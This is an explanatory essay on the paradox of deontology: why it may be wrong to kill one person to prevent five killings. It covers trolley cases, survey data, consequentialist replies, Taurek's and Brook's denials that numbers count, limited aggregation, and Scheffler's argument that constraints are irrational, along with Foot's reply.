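# The paradox of deontology: why it can be wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings

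## The case and the terms needed to describe it

The paradox of deontology is a problem in moral philosophy about rules such as the one against killing innocent people. Common-sense morality contains a strong form of that rule, which forbids killing an innocent person even to stop others from killing. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how anyone could justify such a strong rule, and Samuel Scheffler gave the problem its best-known statement in the 1980s.

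In the usual case, five people are each about to murder a different innocent victim. A sixth person, the protagonist, can prevent all five murders, but only by killing an innocent bystander. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), which borrows the case from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, doesn't specify how the one killing prevents the other five, because the argument doesn't depend on it. The protagonist must choose between five murders committed by others and one killing that he commits himself.

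Many people judge that he must not kill the one person, but this judgment is surprisingly hard to defend. If killing an innocent person is wrong, then five such killings seem worse than one. Yet the rule against killing forbids the only act that would reduce the number of killings from five to one.

### Three simpler cases

Philosophers came to this case through simpler ones. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on a track, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. Most people would turn it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put the case to visitors to a website in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, and an average of 81 percent per country chose to turn the trolley. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked whether a passenger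 on an out-of-control train may turn it in the same way, and 89 percent said she may. Philosophers are a little less inclined to turn the trolley. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of the profession, 63 percent accepted or leaned toward turning it and 13 percent toward leaving it alone, while most of the others picked neither answer.

Footbridge also sets one life against five, but the bystander now stands on a bridge above the track, next to a large man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. His body will stop the trolley, and he will die. The two studies of the public got very different results for this case. Of the people Hauser and colleagues questioned, 11 percent thought the push permissible, while Awad and colleagues found a country average of 51 percent in favor of pushing. Part of the gap may be a real change in opinion, since Awad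 and colleagues cite other data in which acceptance has risen for decades, to somewhere between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990. Part may come from who answered, since both groups were volunteers who had found a website, and about a third of the later group were young, college-educated men. The wording of the questions also differed, and a person can think an act permissible without thinking that one should do it.

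So it would be wrong to say that nearly everyone condemns the push. The difference between the two cases is much better supported. In all 42 countries, more people endorsed the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge. Philosophers also endorse it less often in Footbridge, where 22 percent favor pushing and 56 percent oppose it.

In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. The surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy patient who has come in for a routine check-up and using his organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the reaction to this killing as universal condemnation, which is a slight overstatement, because anyone who judges acts purely by their results has to approve of it if the case excludes all other effects, such as panic among other patients. Still, the condemnation is widespread enough that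 Transplant has become a stock objection to judging acts that way.

In each of these stories, one person dies and five live if the agent acts, so the number of deaths cannot explain why people react to them so differently. An obvious possible explanation is the victim's role. In Switch, turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, whereas in Footbridge and Transplant the rescue cannot work without the victim's body.

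### From a runaway trolley to five murderers

None of these stories yet contains the paradox, because the five deaths would be caused by a trolley or kidney failure, neither of which can break a moral rule. Someone who refuses to push the large man is choosing between one killing and five deaths. She can say without paradox that killings are so much worse than deaths that one killing outweighs five deaths, whether or not that is true.

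Bruns (2021), in the doctoral thesis *The Paradox of Deontology*, removes this reply by changing the stories so that both options involve killing. In his version of Footbridge, a villain has tied five strangers to the track, started the trolley and fled, so pushing the large man would prevent five murders. In his version of Transplant, the surgeon knows that if she does not kill her one healthy patient, a colleague will kill two others and use their organs to save the same five people. The five dying patients survive whatever the surgeon does, so the choice is between one killing and two.

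One can fairly object that the colleague could simply decide not to kill anybody, and ask why the surgeon should become a killer because of what someone else has decided to do. Bruns grants that the link between the killings looks artificial in such stories. The villain's flight matters in the trolley case because the trolley is already moving and no further choice of his could stop it. Even there, the bystander faces her choice only because somebody else has done wrong. If everyone kept the rule against killing, nobody would have to ask whether to break it to prevent others from breaking it.

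The philosopher Ulrike Heuer separates two questions that are easy to confuse in these stories. The first is why a person should not kill when killing would save more lives. The second is why a person should not break a rule when doing so would lead to fewer breaches of the same rule. Switch, Footbridge and Transplant, in their original forms, raise only the first question. The five-murderers case raises the second, which is the paradox in its strict form.

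The name is reserved in this way because a defender of the rule can answer the question about lives by pointing to something that killings have and mere deaths lack. Perhaps a killer treats the victim as a thing to dispose of, which a trolley does not do. An answer of this type no longer helps when the alternative to one killing is five killings, because whatever makes killing wrong will occur once if the protagonist acts and five times if he does not.

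The distinction also limits what we can infer from the survey figures. Someone could think murder far worse than accidental death and therefore want as few murders as possible. She would condemn the surgeon in the original Transplant and refuse to push the man in the original Footbridge, but she would still kill the bystander to stop the five murderers. Nozick called this sort of position a "utilitarianism of rights", which counts violations of rights among the bad things to be minimized. A philosopher who declines to push the large man may hold that position or may think it wrong to kill even to prevent killings, and we can't tell which from her answer.

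### What a constraint is

A constraint is a moral rule that forbids doing X even to prevent more X-ing. Every serious moral theory forbids killing in ordinary circumstances, but that prohibition is a constraint only if it still applies when killing would reduce the number of killings. Someone who breaks a constraint to achieve that reduction commits a minimizing violation. "Violation" here means only that someone has done what the rule forbids, since whether minimizing violations are wrong is the question in dispute.

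Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, calls constraints "agent-centred restrictions" and defines them slightly more carefully. He adds that the violation must have no other morally relevant consequences, which excludes side issues such as the worry that one killing will set an example and lead to others. His definition requires only that it be impermissible "at least sometimes" to break the rule in order to minimize breaches of it, which leaves room for two kinds of view.

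On one view, constraints are absolute, meaning that they hold no matter how many acts of the forbidden kind a person could prevent by violating them. The article *Deontology* gives the example of the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. On the alternative view, threshold deontology, constraints hold only until enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist might forbid killing one person to prevent ten killings but allow it to prevent a hundred. A constraint that is absolute in this sense may still yield to considerations of other kinds. For example, a person could hold that one must never break a promise to prevent other broken promises, however many, but that one may break a promise to prevent a murder.

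Killing is the most discussed example, but Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, states the pattern so that it also covers lying. Suppose Anna can stop two colleagues from each lying to a client, but only by lying to a client of her own. If it is wrong for her to lie, even though there would be one lie instead of two, then there is a constraint on lying.

Promises work in a similar way. In an example from Bruns, Max has made a promise that she can keep only if Chloe breaks two. It seems reasonable for Max to put her own promise first. *Consequentializing Constraints* draws the natural lesson from such judgments that common-sense morality does not treat broken promises simply as bad events for everyone to minimize.

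The promise is less puzzling than the killing because Max gave her word to a particular person, who therefore has a claim on her that the people waiting on Chloe do not have. The rule against killing binds everyone toward everyone else and does not depend on any such undertaking. Heuer concludes that the difficulty concerns the ethics of killing and not constraints in general, while Bruns thinks that the puzzle arises from the idea of a constraint itself. Max's case at least makes it hard to maintain that every rule of the form "do not do X even to prevent more X-ing" must be absurd.

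### Consequentialism, deontology and two kinds of reason

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. A consequentialist can care about more than happiness and survival. For example, she may count a killing as bad in itself, in addition to the death it causes. This gives her a further reason to condemn the surgeon in Transplant, but it doesn't change her verdict in the five-murderers case, because one killing is still less bad than five.

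Deontology, from the Greek word for duty, is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. The paradox arises from the constraints these views include. Deontologists usually also believe in special duties, for example to one's own children, and in a limit to how much morality can demand of anyone. Whether people call themselves deontologists is a poor guide to how they judge particular cases. In the 2020 survey, 32 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward deontology, 31 percent toward consequentialism and 37 percent toward virtue ethics, which puts good character at the center, with some choosing more than one. Since 56 percent were against pushing the man in Footbridge, many who opposed it must think of themselves as something other than deontologists.

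Many writers draw the contrast between the two families in terms of reasons. A reason or aim is agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it, as "that I not kill" does. It is agent-neutral if it is the same for everyone, as "that there be fewer killings" is. *Deontology* uses the example of parents. If every parent aims to care for her own children, different parents have different aims. If instead everyone shares the single aim that there be as much parental care as possible, a mother might have to neglect her own children to get several other parents to look after theirs. It can be a fact that a mother has a reason to feed her son that a stranger lacks, so calling a reason agent-relative does not make it a matter of opinion or imply that morality varies from one culture to another.

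Constraints look agent-relative. Suppose I can stop you from killing two innocent people only by killing one myself. I should do it if my aim is that there be fewer killings, but not if my aim is that I not kill. Many philosophers therefore call constraints "agent-relative" or "agent-centred". Bruns reasonably avoids these names, because a definition should not settle in advance what justifies a constraint. The wording of a rule may refer to the agent while its justification lies elsewhere, perhaps in something about the victim that gives everybody the same reason to respect her.

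### Why "paradox" is a loose word

In logic, a paradox is an argument from premises that seem true to a conclusion that seems impossible, typically a contradiction. The rule against killing does not lead to such a conclusion in the five-murderers case. It forbids each of six agents, the five murderers and the protagonist, to kill. All six can obey it together, and if they do, nobody dies. Adding that five killings are worse than one does not produce a contradiction either. A critic would need a further premise, such as the claim that it can never be wrong to bring about the better of two outcomes, which deontologists deny.

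Scheffler writes of an "air of paradox" and asks how it can be rational to forbid an act that would minimize the very conduct that the rule prohibits. His argument relies on a principle about the rational pursuit of goals. Brandon Hogan, by contrast, speaks of an apparent inconsistency, but the clash he describes is between what deontologists forbid and what they should prefer, namely that more people keep the rule. A person can prefer an outcome and still think it wrong to do what would bring it about, as when someone would like to have a relative's money but thinks it wrong to steal it.

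The accusation comes closest to one of incoherence when it is made against theories that base constraints on victims' rights and hold that these rights give everyone the same reasons. If Mary's and Susan's rights matter as much as John's, and everyone has equal reason to protect all three, why is it wrong for anyone to violate John's rights to prevent the violation of Mary's and Susan's? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virulent form of the paradox and holds that most kinds of deontology escape it. Those kinds still face the moral form, the complaint that constraints require people to leave the world worse than they could have made it.

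That complaint can mean that constraints are unreasonable, because they direct people away from a goal that the rule itself seems to give them. It can also mean, more mildly, that constraints are unmotivated, because nobody has explained why the protagonist should hold back, even though holding back may well be right. According to Bruns, most critics mainly doubt that anyone can find a convincing rationale for a general principle forbidding minimizing violations. They have less doubt that such violations are sometimes wrong.

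## What judgments about cases show against consequentialism and aggregation

If it is wrong to kill the bystander even to stop the five murderers, then any moral theory on which the protagonist should kill him is false. All arguments from cases work this way. A theory implies a verdict, people who think about the case reject the verdict, and we must give up either the theory or the judgment. How much the argument proves depends on how far we can trust the judgment and on which theories really imply the verdict. It is easy to be wrong about which theories do. Transplant, the stock case against consequentialism, counts against fewer consequentialist theories than its popularity suggests.

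### What act consequentialism requires

The usual target is act consequentialism. According to Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), such theories impartially rank overall outcomes from best to worst, so that the ranking is the same for everyone. They then require every agent to produce the highest-ranked outcome available. An "outcome" here includes the act itself.

In Transplant, the surgeon chooses between one murder and five deaths from organ failure. Suppose each death has a badness of 1 and a murder has an additional badness of *k*. The total badness is then 1 + *k* if she kills and 5 if she does not, so consequentialism requires her to kill if *k* is below 4 and forbids it if *k* is above 4. A classical utilitarian, who ranks outcomes only by the total satisfaction in them, sets *k* at zero and must approve of the operation. A consequentialist who thinks a murder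 is more than five times as bad as a death from illness will condemn it.

The same calculation gives a different result in the case of the five murderers. If the protagonist kills, the total is 1 + *k*. If he refrains, it is 5(1 + *k*). The difference is 4(1 + *k*), so he must kill whatever *k* is, and a higher *k* only strengthens the case for killing. Someone who thinks a murder is as bad as a hundred accidental deaths has a hundred times as much reason to want the bystander murdered as someone who thinks it is no worse than one accidental death.

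The argument requires only that the six killings are equally bad and that five of them are worse than one, not that badness comes in units. Treating killing as even worse therefore does not let a consequentialist avoid the conclusion that the one person should be killed in the five-murderers case.

### The utilitarianism of rights

Nozick made this point about rights. Many critics had thought that utilitarianism's mistake was to leave the importance of respecting people's rights out of its conception of the good. His "utilitarianism of rights" repairs this omission by replacing the goal of maximizing happiness with that of minimizing rights violations, weighted by their seriousness.

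A utilitarianism of rights condemns the surgeon in Transplant. It can also handle a case that Bruns discusses, in which you could murder your rich uncle, inherit his millions and use them to save many people from starvation. If the starvation doesn't violate anyone's rights, the theory requires you to leave your uncle alone. Bruns then adds that unless you murder your uncle, a man called James will murder his own two uncles, who are slightly less wealthy, and use their money to save the same people. Now the choice is between one violation and two, so the theory requires you to murder your uncle.

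Nozick's example is a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. The punishment would violate that man's rights, but the mob will violate many people's rights if it carries on, so a theory that tells us to minimize rights violations may well require the punishment.

So valuing rights, however highly, is not enough to produce a constraint. Nozick instead treated rights as limits on the pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. He observed that Kant told people never to treat anyone merely as a means, rather than to minimize such treatment. Nozick himself asked whether it can be rational to care about rights in this way.

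Switch also presents a difficulty, because turning the trolley kills a worker. If killing is bad enough to rule out the operation in Transplant, it seems bad enough to rule out turning the trolley, which most people would do. A utilitarian of rights who wants both verdicts needs a right that the surgeon violates and the bystander at the switch does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a candidate, a right not to be used as a means to other people's benefit without one's consent. This right separates the two cases, since only the surgeon needs her victim's body. But if the goal is to minimize violations of this right, the theory will still require using one person to prevent five others from being used.

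A consequentialist could avoid the result by giving each agent a separate ranking, on which the agent's own killings are worse than other people's. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, argues that consequentialism may even provide the best account of constraints. But separate rankings abandon the impartial ranking in Scheffler's definition. If consequentialists keep that ranking, their theory requires the killing, and they have to explain why so many people think it is wrong.

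### Accepting the verdict

The boldest response is that people who accept constraints are mistaken. Bruns names Shelly Kagan, in *The Limits of Morality*, as perhaps the best example of a philosopher who rejects constraints outright. This position is more plausible than a list of unpleasant cases suggests. Scheffler notes that Bernard Williams predicted we would soon hear no more of utilitarianism, and asks why this has not happened. He answers that utilitarianism incorporates a "deeply plausible-sounding feature", the idea that one may always do what would lead to the best outcome.

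Scheffler himself felt the force of the cases. He recalls that as an undergraduate he found utilitarianism "thoroughly abhorrent" and was drawn to deontology. His doubts grew when he tried to work out how anyone could defend deontology and found surprisingly few persuasive explanations. If nobody can explain why a minimizing violation is wrong, we have some reason to doubt the judgment that it is wrong.

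The principle that one may always bring about the best outcome also rests on a judgment. We accept it because it sounds right when stated in general terms, and the five-murderers case is one of the few places where we can check whether we really believe it. A consequentialist who distrusts our reaction to the case needs to explain why that reaction is less reliable than our reaction to the principle. Some look for an explanation in the psychology of moral judgment. Without one, it is hard to see why we should favor the principle.

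Bruns thinks the consequentialist verdict looks easier to accept than it is because the usual examples are killing and torture, which philosophers have discussed for so long that they can do it with some detachment. He suspects that the same people would hesitate to say that it is right to rape or enslave one person to prevent more rapes or enslavements, but he admits that this suspicion is not an argument. A critic of constraints could reply that strong revulsion is a poor guide to what is right, but anyone who rejects constraints altogether has to accept the verdicts about rape and enslavement too.

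### Blaming the side effects

Other consequentialists deny that their theory has the awful implication. If surgeons murdered patients for their organs, people would stop coming for check-ups. The surgeon might get caught, or the transplants might fail. A sensible consequentialist would therefore leave the healthy patient alone.

This is a good reason to think that consequentialists would make safe doctors, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the case excludes such effects. Restoring some uncertainty makes less difference than one might expect. As Scheffler mentions, most act consequentialists tell agents to go by expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. Suppose that the killing is no worse than any other death and that each of the five transplants has the same chance of success. Operating then saves more lives than it takes, on average, if that chance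 is better than one in five.

Perhaps nobody can imagine a hospital in which such a murder has no further effects, so people who condemn the surgeon are still reacting to real hospitals. That may be true, but it repeats the previous reply, that the judgment about the case as described is unreliable. Side effects are even less help with the five murderers, since five murders will normally cause more fear and grief than one. Where side effects do make killing the one worse overall, they still seem to give the wrong explanation of why it is wrong. If the surgeon's act is wrong, this is surely because of what she does to the man on the table, and the alarm of other patients is secondary.

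Satisficing consequentialists require people only to produce an outcome that is good enough, but this lower standard doesn't produce a constraint against killing either. If refraining counted as good enough, the protagonist would be free to refrain, but he would also be free to kill, because killing has the better outcome. A constraint has to forbid killing even when it has the better outcome.

### Moving to rules

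Rule consequentialism, by contrast, does forbid the killing, because it judges rules by their results and acts by the rules. *Deontology* sets out Brad Hooker's version, on which an act is wrong if it violates the code that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people internalized it. Ordinary people have to be able to learn this code and live by it, so its rules must be fairly simple. A rule that allowed killing whenever killing did more good would be hard to apply, and teaching it would weaken people's valuable reluctance to kill. The best code therefore contains a plain constraint against killing the innocent, which has an exception for catastrophes but does not let people break it to get others to keep it.

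So judgments about the five-murderers case do not count against rule consequentialism. The objection to it is that its defenders cannot explain why anyone should obey the rule in that case. Suppose the protagonist knows that killing the bystander will mean four fewer murders, that nobody will find out, and that he won't become any readier to kill in future. The rule exists because of the good it does, and here he can do more good by breaking it. Insisting that he obey it anyway looks like what critics call rule worship. If the rule consequentialist instead adds an exception for every case in which breaking the rule would do more good, the rule permits exactly what act consequentialism permits.

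Hooker answers the second half of this dilemma by arguing that a code full of exceptions would be too hard to teach, so the exceptions don't belong in the best code and the theory does not collapse. But this makes the bystander's protection depend on how much moral detail people can absorb. *Deontology* remarks that rules fit for angels might be disastrous for humans. Presumably angels could follow a rule that allowed minimizing violations without ever misusing it, so the bystander would lose his protection although nothing about him had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that such theories struggle to explain why a person who breaks the rule has wronged the victim in particular, who seems to have a complaint of his own.

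Two-level theories keep the standard of act consequentialism but tell people not to deliberate by it all the time. Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead the life that does the most good, and he may find that this requires a character that sometimes makes him knowingly do the wrong thing. A person with such a character might be unable to bring himself to kill the bystander. Railton can explain why the killing repels us and say that we are right to want people to be like this. But on his theory the refusal is still wrong, so the theory contains no constraint. If its supporters also kept the standard from the public, for fear that people would misapply it, they would be recommending a morality that has to stay secret to work.

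### The separateness of persons

None of these replies challenges the premise that five killings are worse than one. Some opponents of consequentialism attack it by denying that we can add up what happens to different people. If they are right, the protagonist has no larger total of wrongs or losses to prevent.

Nozick gave the best-known argument for this denial. People often accept some pain now for a greater benefit later, as when they go to the dentist to avoid worse pain. In that case the same person suffers and benefits. A society that accepts the death of one member to save five is different, because no single person bears the loss and receives the benefit. Someone who kills the bystander harms him and benefits others, and their gains do not compensate him. Philosophers call the underlying fact the separateness of persons. Nozick concluded that the lives of others never outweigh one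 person's life so as to produce a greater social good.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from the observation that people are distinct. The observation may show that imposing a loss on one person for others' benefit always needs a special justification, without showing that no benefit could ever be large enough. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Arneson accuses Nozick of making this kind of move from "to some extent" to "entirely". The argument also applies to more people than Nozick's use of it suggests, because each of the five victims is a separate person with only one life, and the bystander's survival does not compensate any of them.

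### Taurek's denial that numbers count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, extends the idea to rescue. He imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug and that six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think he should save the five unless there is some special reason not to, but Taurek thinks he has no such duty.

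Taurek first supposes that David is someone he knows and likes. He would then save David, and he doesn't think this would be wrong. But merely liking someone does not normally release a person from a serious duty. If the five had a contract for the drug, for example, Taurek could hardly get out of it by saying that he preferred David. So if liking David makes it permissible to save him, there was probably never a duty to save the five.

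To support this, Taurek supposes that the drug belongs to David, and asks whether anyone could persuade him to give it up on the ground that five deaths are worse than one. David might ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would be worse off if they died, but David's own death would be far worse for him than theirs. Taurek thinks that David may keep the drug without wronging anybody. He then argues that another owner with no special obligations may take David's side and do for David what David could permissibly do for himself.

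The last step is the weakest. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that the same reasoning applies when only two people are involved. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the second stranger could permissibly save his own arm rather than the first stranger's life, and if what we ought to do must match what he ought to do, then it cannot be true that we ought to save the life. Taurek accepts that we may save the arm, but many people will take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Parfit asks whether there is some difference between the stranger and us, and an obvious one is that the arm is his. A person may be allowed to refuse a great sacrifice without everyone else being allowed to refuse it on his behalf.

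Taurek's more direct argument does not rely on friends or owners. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five in one room before one in another, because together the five are worth more. He does not think of people in that way. He is moved to rescue someone by what that person stands to lose, and none of the five would lose more by dying because four others died too. He observes that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. When all six are strangers, he would therefore flip a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

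Taurek's argument about numbers makes the five-murderers case look less paradoxical, because if five murders are no worse than one, the protagonist has no greater evil to prevent. But it does not make it wrong to kill the bystander. If nothing else mattered, neither option would be worse than the other, and the protagonist could flip a coin to decide whether to commit murder. Taurek would not accept that. He says that if the five attacked David to get his drug, they would be murderers and David could rightly defend himself. He is assuming a rule against killing that does not come from his argument about numbers.

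### Applying the same denial to wrongs

Brook (2007), in *Deontology, Paradox, and Moral Evil*, gave a similar response to the paradox itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he denies that we can compare outcomes containing more violations with those containing fewer. One can defend this by appealing to the separateness of persons, since every wrong is a wrong to somebody and nobody suffers the combined wrong of five murders. If five murders are in no sense worse than one, we can't object that a constraint makes things worse by allowing the five.

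The argument seems to prove too much. Nobody suffers the combined harm of five deaths either, so by the same reasoning five deaths are no worse than one, and we have no reason to turn the trolley in Switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out an even stranger consequence, that if the trolley were heading for the one worker, the numbers would give us no reason against turning it toward the five.

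A defender of Brook might reply that deaths can be added together even though wrongs cannot. If a police officer can reach only one of two buildings in time, one where a gunman is about to murder five people and another where a gunman is about to murder one, she should surely go to the five. On this view, she should do so because five deaths are worse than one, even though five wrongs are not worse than one. That verdict is acceptable, but the defender has to explain why the absence of a combined victim matters for wrongs and not for deaths. He also has to admit that the protagonist could prevent a net loss of four lives, so he still needs to explain why the protagonist may not kill one person to do so.

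Taurek's view also has trouble when groups overlap, as he acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose we could save Ann alone, Ann and Ben together, or Carl alone. It would be perverse to save only Ann when we could also save Ben without making anyone worse off. Yet by Taurek's reasoning, saving Carl is neither better nor worse than saving Ann, and neither better nor worse than saving both Ann and Ben. If this meant that the outcomes were equally good, saving Ann alone would be as good as saving both, which it isn't. Taurek can reply that he only denied that either outcome was better and never ranked them as equal, but he then needs another way to guide choices among the three. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that the view leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it.

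Most deontologists do not follow Taurek. Their case against consequentialism rests largely on judgments about examples like Transplant, and many people are at least as sure that one should save five strangers rather than one. It would be odd to trust the first kind of judgment and dismiss the second. Some deontologists favor a coin flip or a weighted lottery, which in Taurek's case might give the five a five-in-six chance. Many others would save the five, because they think each additional person's life has to make some difference to what we do.

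One can explain this without mentioning a total. David's claim to the drug balances the claim of one of the five, and the remaining four claims then decide in favor of saving the five. But the same reasoning applies to the murders. The bystander's life balances the life of one victim, and the protagonist could still save four others. So any reason a deontologist has for saving the five in the rescue case seems to restore the reason to kill in the five-murderers case.

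### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is a middle position between adding up all harms and adding up none. On this view, harms to different people add up only when they are serious enough compared with the worst harm any one person faces on the other side. Five deaths outweigh one, and a very large number of people losing a leg might too, but a million headaches never could, because a headache is too minor to weigh against a life. The view keeps what is attractive in Taurek's remark about migraines without requiring a coin flip between saving one person and saving fifty.

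The best-known problem for limited aggregation is where to draw the line. If enough lost legs can outweigh a death, enough of some slightly smaller injury can presumably outweigh the lost legs, and so on down to headaches. Each step looks acceptable, and together they link death to headaches, yet the view forbids trading one directly for the other. Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Still, limited aggregation fits ordinary judgments about rescue better than unlimited aggregation or none.

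It does not supply a constraint. It forbids killing one person to cure a million headaches, but it would equally forbid letting one person die to cure them, so the ban is not specific to killing. In Transplant, the harm on each side is death, so the harms add up, five deaths outweigh one, and on this view the surgeon should operate. In the five-murderers case the harms match even more closely, since all six people face murder, so the protagonist should kill.

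A supporter of limited aggregation could avoid these verdicts by holding that a person's claim not to be killed is much stronger than a claim to be saved. This would protect the healthy patient in Transplant, because the five patients have only claims to be saved. Protecting the bystander would take a further step, because the five victims also have claims not to be killed, and these outweigh the bystander's if everyone's claims count equally for everyone. The supporter has to add that the victims hold those claims against their murderers and can claim only rescue from the protagonist. The protagonist then faces one strong claim and five weaker ones, but the difference in strength depends on whom each claim binds, and no theory of how to add harms explains that.

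## The argument that constraints are irrational

Many people judge that killing the bystander is wrong, and no theory of how to add up harms explains why. Some philosophers suspect a deeper problem, which is that a rule against killing even to prevent more killings does not make sense. Nozick raised this suspicion in 1974, in a short passage that Bruns identifies as the source of the problem in its familiar form. Nozick asked how someone's concern that people not violate a rule can lead her to refuse to violate it when refusing will mean more violations.

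Nozick asked a question without setting out an argument. Scheffler supplied the argument, in his 1982 book and then in his 1985 reply to the philosopher Philippa Foot. Applied to the five murderers, it goes roughly like this:

1. Killing an innocent person is morally objectionable, whoever does it.
2. It is therefore morally preferable that no such killings occur than that any occur.
3. It is also morally preferable that fewer occur rather than more.
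4. If someone accepts that a goal is desirable, then, other things equal, it is rational for her to choose the option that is certain to achieve it better.
5. Killing the bystander is certain to result in one killing instead of five, and the options do not differ in any other morally relevant way.
6. So, other things equal, it is rational for someone who objects to killing to kill the bystander.
7. The constraint forbids her to do so.

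Scheffler calls the principle in step 4 maximizing rationality. He describes the result as a clash between "the morality of common sense and the rationality of common sense".

### What the steps assume

Step 1 assumes that killings are objectionable from some standpoint wider than the killer's own interests. Step 2 adds very little. Anyone who morally prefers a day without murders to a day with some accepts Step 2, and doesn't need a theory that ranks whole states of the world to do so.

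The move from "none" in step 2 to "fewer" in step 3 is questionable. As Bruns reports, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen points out that someone whose goal is that no violations occur will fail whatever he does in the five-murderers case. Bruns compares this to the children's game Operation, in which a player tries to lift a plastic piece out of a toy patient without touching the metal edge. A player who touches the edge sets off a buzzer and loses, whether she touches it once or five times.

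The comparison shows that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 by logic alone, but Operation is a poor model of murder. A touch matters only because it ends the game, whereas each murder is objectionable in itself. A woman who hopes that nobody in her town will be murdered tonight still cares about everyone else after the first murder. Few deontologists would want to escape the argument by denying that each murder is objectionable in itself.

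Maximizing rationality is familiar from ordinary life. If you want to get to work quickly, it makes sense to take the faster route. The phrase "other things equal" leaves room for other goals, so it can also make sense to take the slower route because it passes through a park. A defender of constraints can therefore look for something at stake in the killing besides the number of killings. Step 5 rules out the easy candidates, such as doubt about whether the killing will stop the murderers.

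### Foot's reply

Foot agreed that constraints look paradoxical and that consequentialism has a "spellbinding force". She traced both to the idea that nobody should ever favor a worse state of affairs over a better one. She replied that in cases like the five murderers, "a better state of affairs" has no clear meaning outside consequentialist theory.

On her view, talk of better and worse outcomes gets its moral meaning from the virtue of benevolence, which aims at the good of others. A benevolent rider who can rescue either a large group or a small one will go to the large group, and we can call this the better outcome. But justice is also a virtue, and it limits what a person may do out of benevolence. When an act would be unjust, we can no longer ask whether the act and its results together would be a better state of affairs. A benevolent person wishes in general for less loss and harm,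 but she does not wish for anybody to kill in order to minimize killings. So someone who refuses to kill one person to prevent five killings is not choosing the worse outcome. A consequentialist who insists otherwise must be using "worse outcome" in a sense that only consequentialism gives it.

Foot published this argument twice. In 1983 she wrote that the expression "good state of affairs" has no meaning when applied to an unjust act and its consequences. She dropped that sentence from the 1985 version but kept the rest of her position.

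Scheffler doubts that the phrase loses its meaning where Foot's argument needs it to. People who deny that we can compare outcomes usually do so because, like Taurek, they refuse to add up benefits to different people, but Foot accepted that maximum welfare has an important place in morality. And someone who says that lying would produce better results but would be unfair is describing an ordinary dilemma, which we understand and which she need not be a consequentialist to face.

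His most damaging answer is that the paradox does not depend on the phrase "better state of affairs", which appears in none of the seven steps. Even if Foot is right about states of affairs, we can still count killings. The protagonist can choose whether one killing or five occur, and nobody can call that description meaningless. Besides the count, the argument requires only the idea that killings are objectionable.

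Scheffler also complains that if the consequentialist is talking nonsense or using a private vocabulary, Foot leaves it a mystery why consequentialism troubles people who reject it. This is a weaker point, because people are often troubled by questions that turn out to rest on a confusion. But Scheffler has a good explanation of his own, which is that consequentialism seems compelling because it applies to morality a way of thinking that we use everywhere else. This also answers the charge that the argument assumes consequentialism from the start, since people can think it sensible to choose the more effective means to a goal without being consequentialists.

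### Why deontologists cannot easily disown the goal

A deontologist might reject step 2 instead. She could say that the rule against killing gives each person the aim of not killing, and that morality includes no goal about how many killings there are overall. The constraint then does not thwart any goal that she accepts.

Scheffler thinks a deontologist gives up too much if she denies that murders are undesirable. Suppose a man could get rich by murdering his business partner and would not be caught. Deontologists say he shouldn't do it, and if he asks why he should give up the money, they will say that morality takes account of more than his own interests. But if it made no difference, from that wider standpoint, whether murders happened, it is hard to see what reason he would have to hold back. Scheffler concludes that deontologists need the idea that murders are undesirable to explain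 why people should not commit them for profit, so they can't abandon it when somebody proposes to reduce the number of murders.

Egoism, the view that each person ought always to pursue her own greatest advantage, avoids this problem. An egoist may say that I should get rich even if this prevents ten other people from getting rich. This advice may be repellent, but it isn't paradoxical, because egoists never claimed that everyone's getting rich was a goal. Deontologists are in a more awkward position, between egoists and consequentialists. They ask people to give up their own advantage for something wider, which egoists question, and then forbid them to promote it as effectively as they can, which consequentialists question.

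Someone with Foot's interest in the virtues could argue, like the egoist, that justice is a trait that helps its possessor live well, and that murder is wrong because a readiness to murder would spoil the murderer's life. Scheffler is not sure that Foot would accept this argument, and he replies that it plainly fails to capture what we think is wrong with murder. If the virtue theorist says instead that a readiness to murder spoils a life because murder is wrong by some other standard, she again needs a standpoint from which murders are objectionable.

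Scheffler's argument has a gap, however. He assumes that the man's reason to give up a profitable murder must depend on its being undesirable that murders occur. A more obvious source of that reason is his business partner's claim not to be killed. That claim could give the man a reason to hold back even if nobody had any preference about the number of murders in the world. Most deontologists do have such a preference, since they think it is bad when one stranger murders another far away. So they should accept step 2, but they need not agree that the rule against murder gets its force from it.

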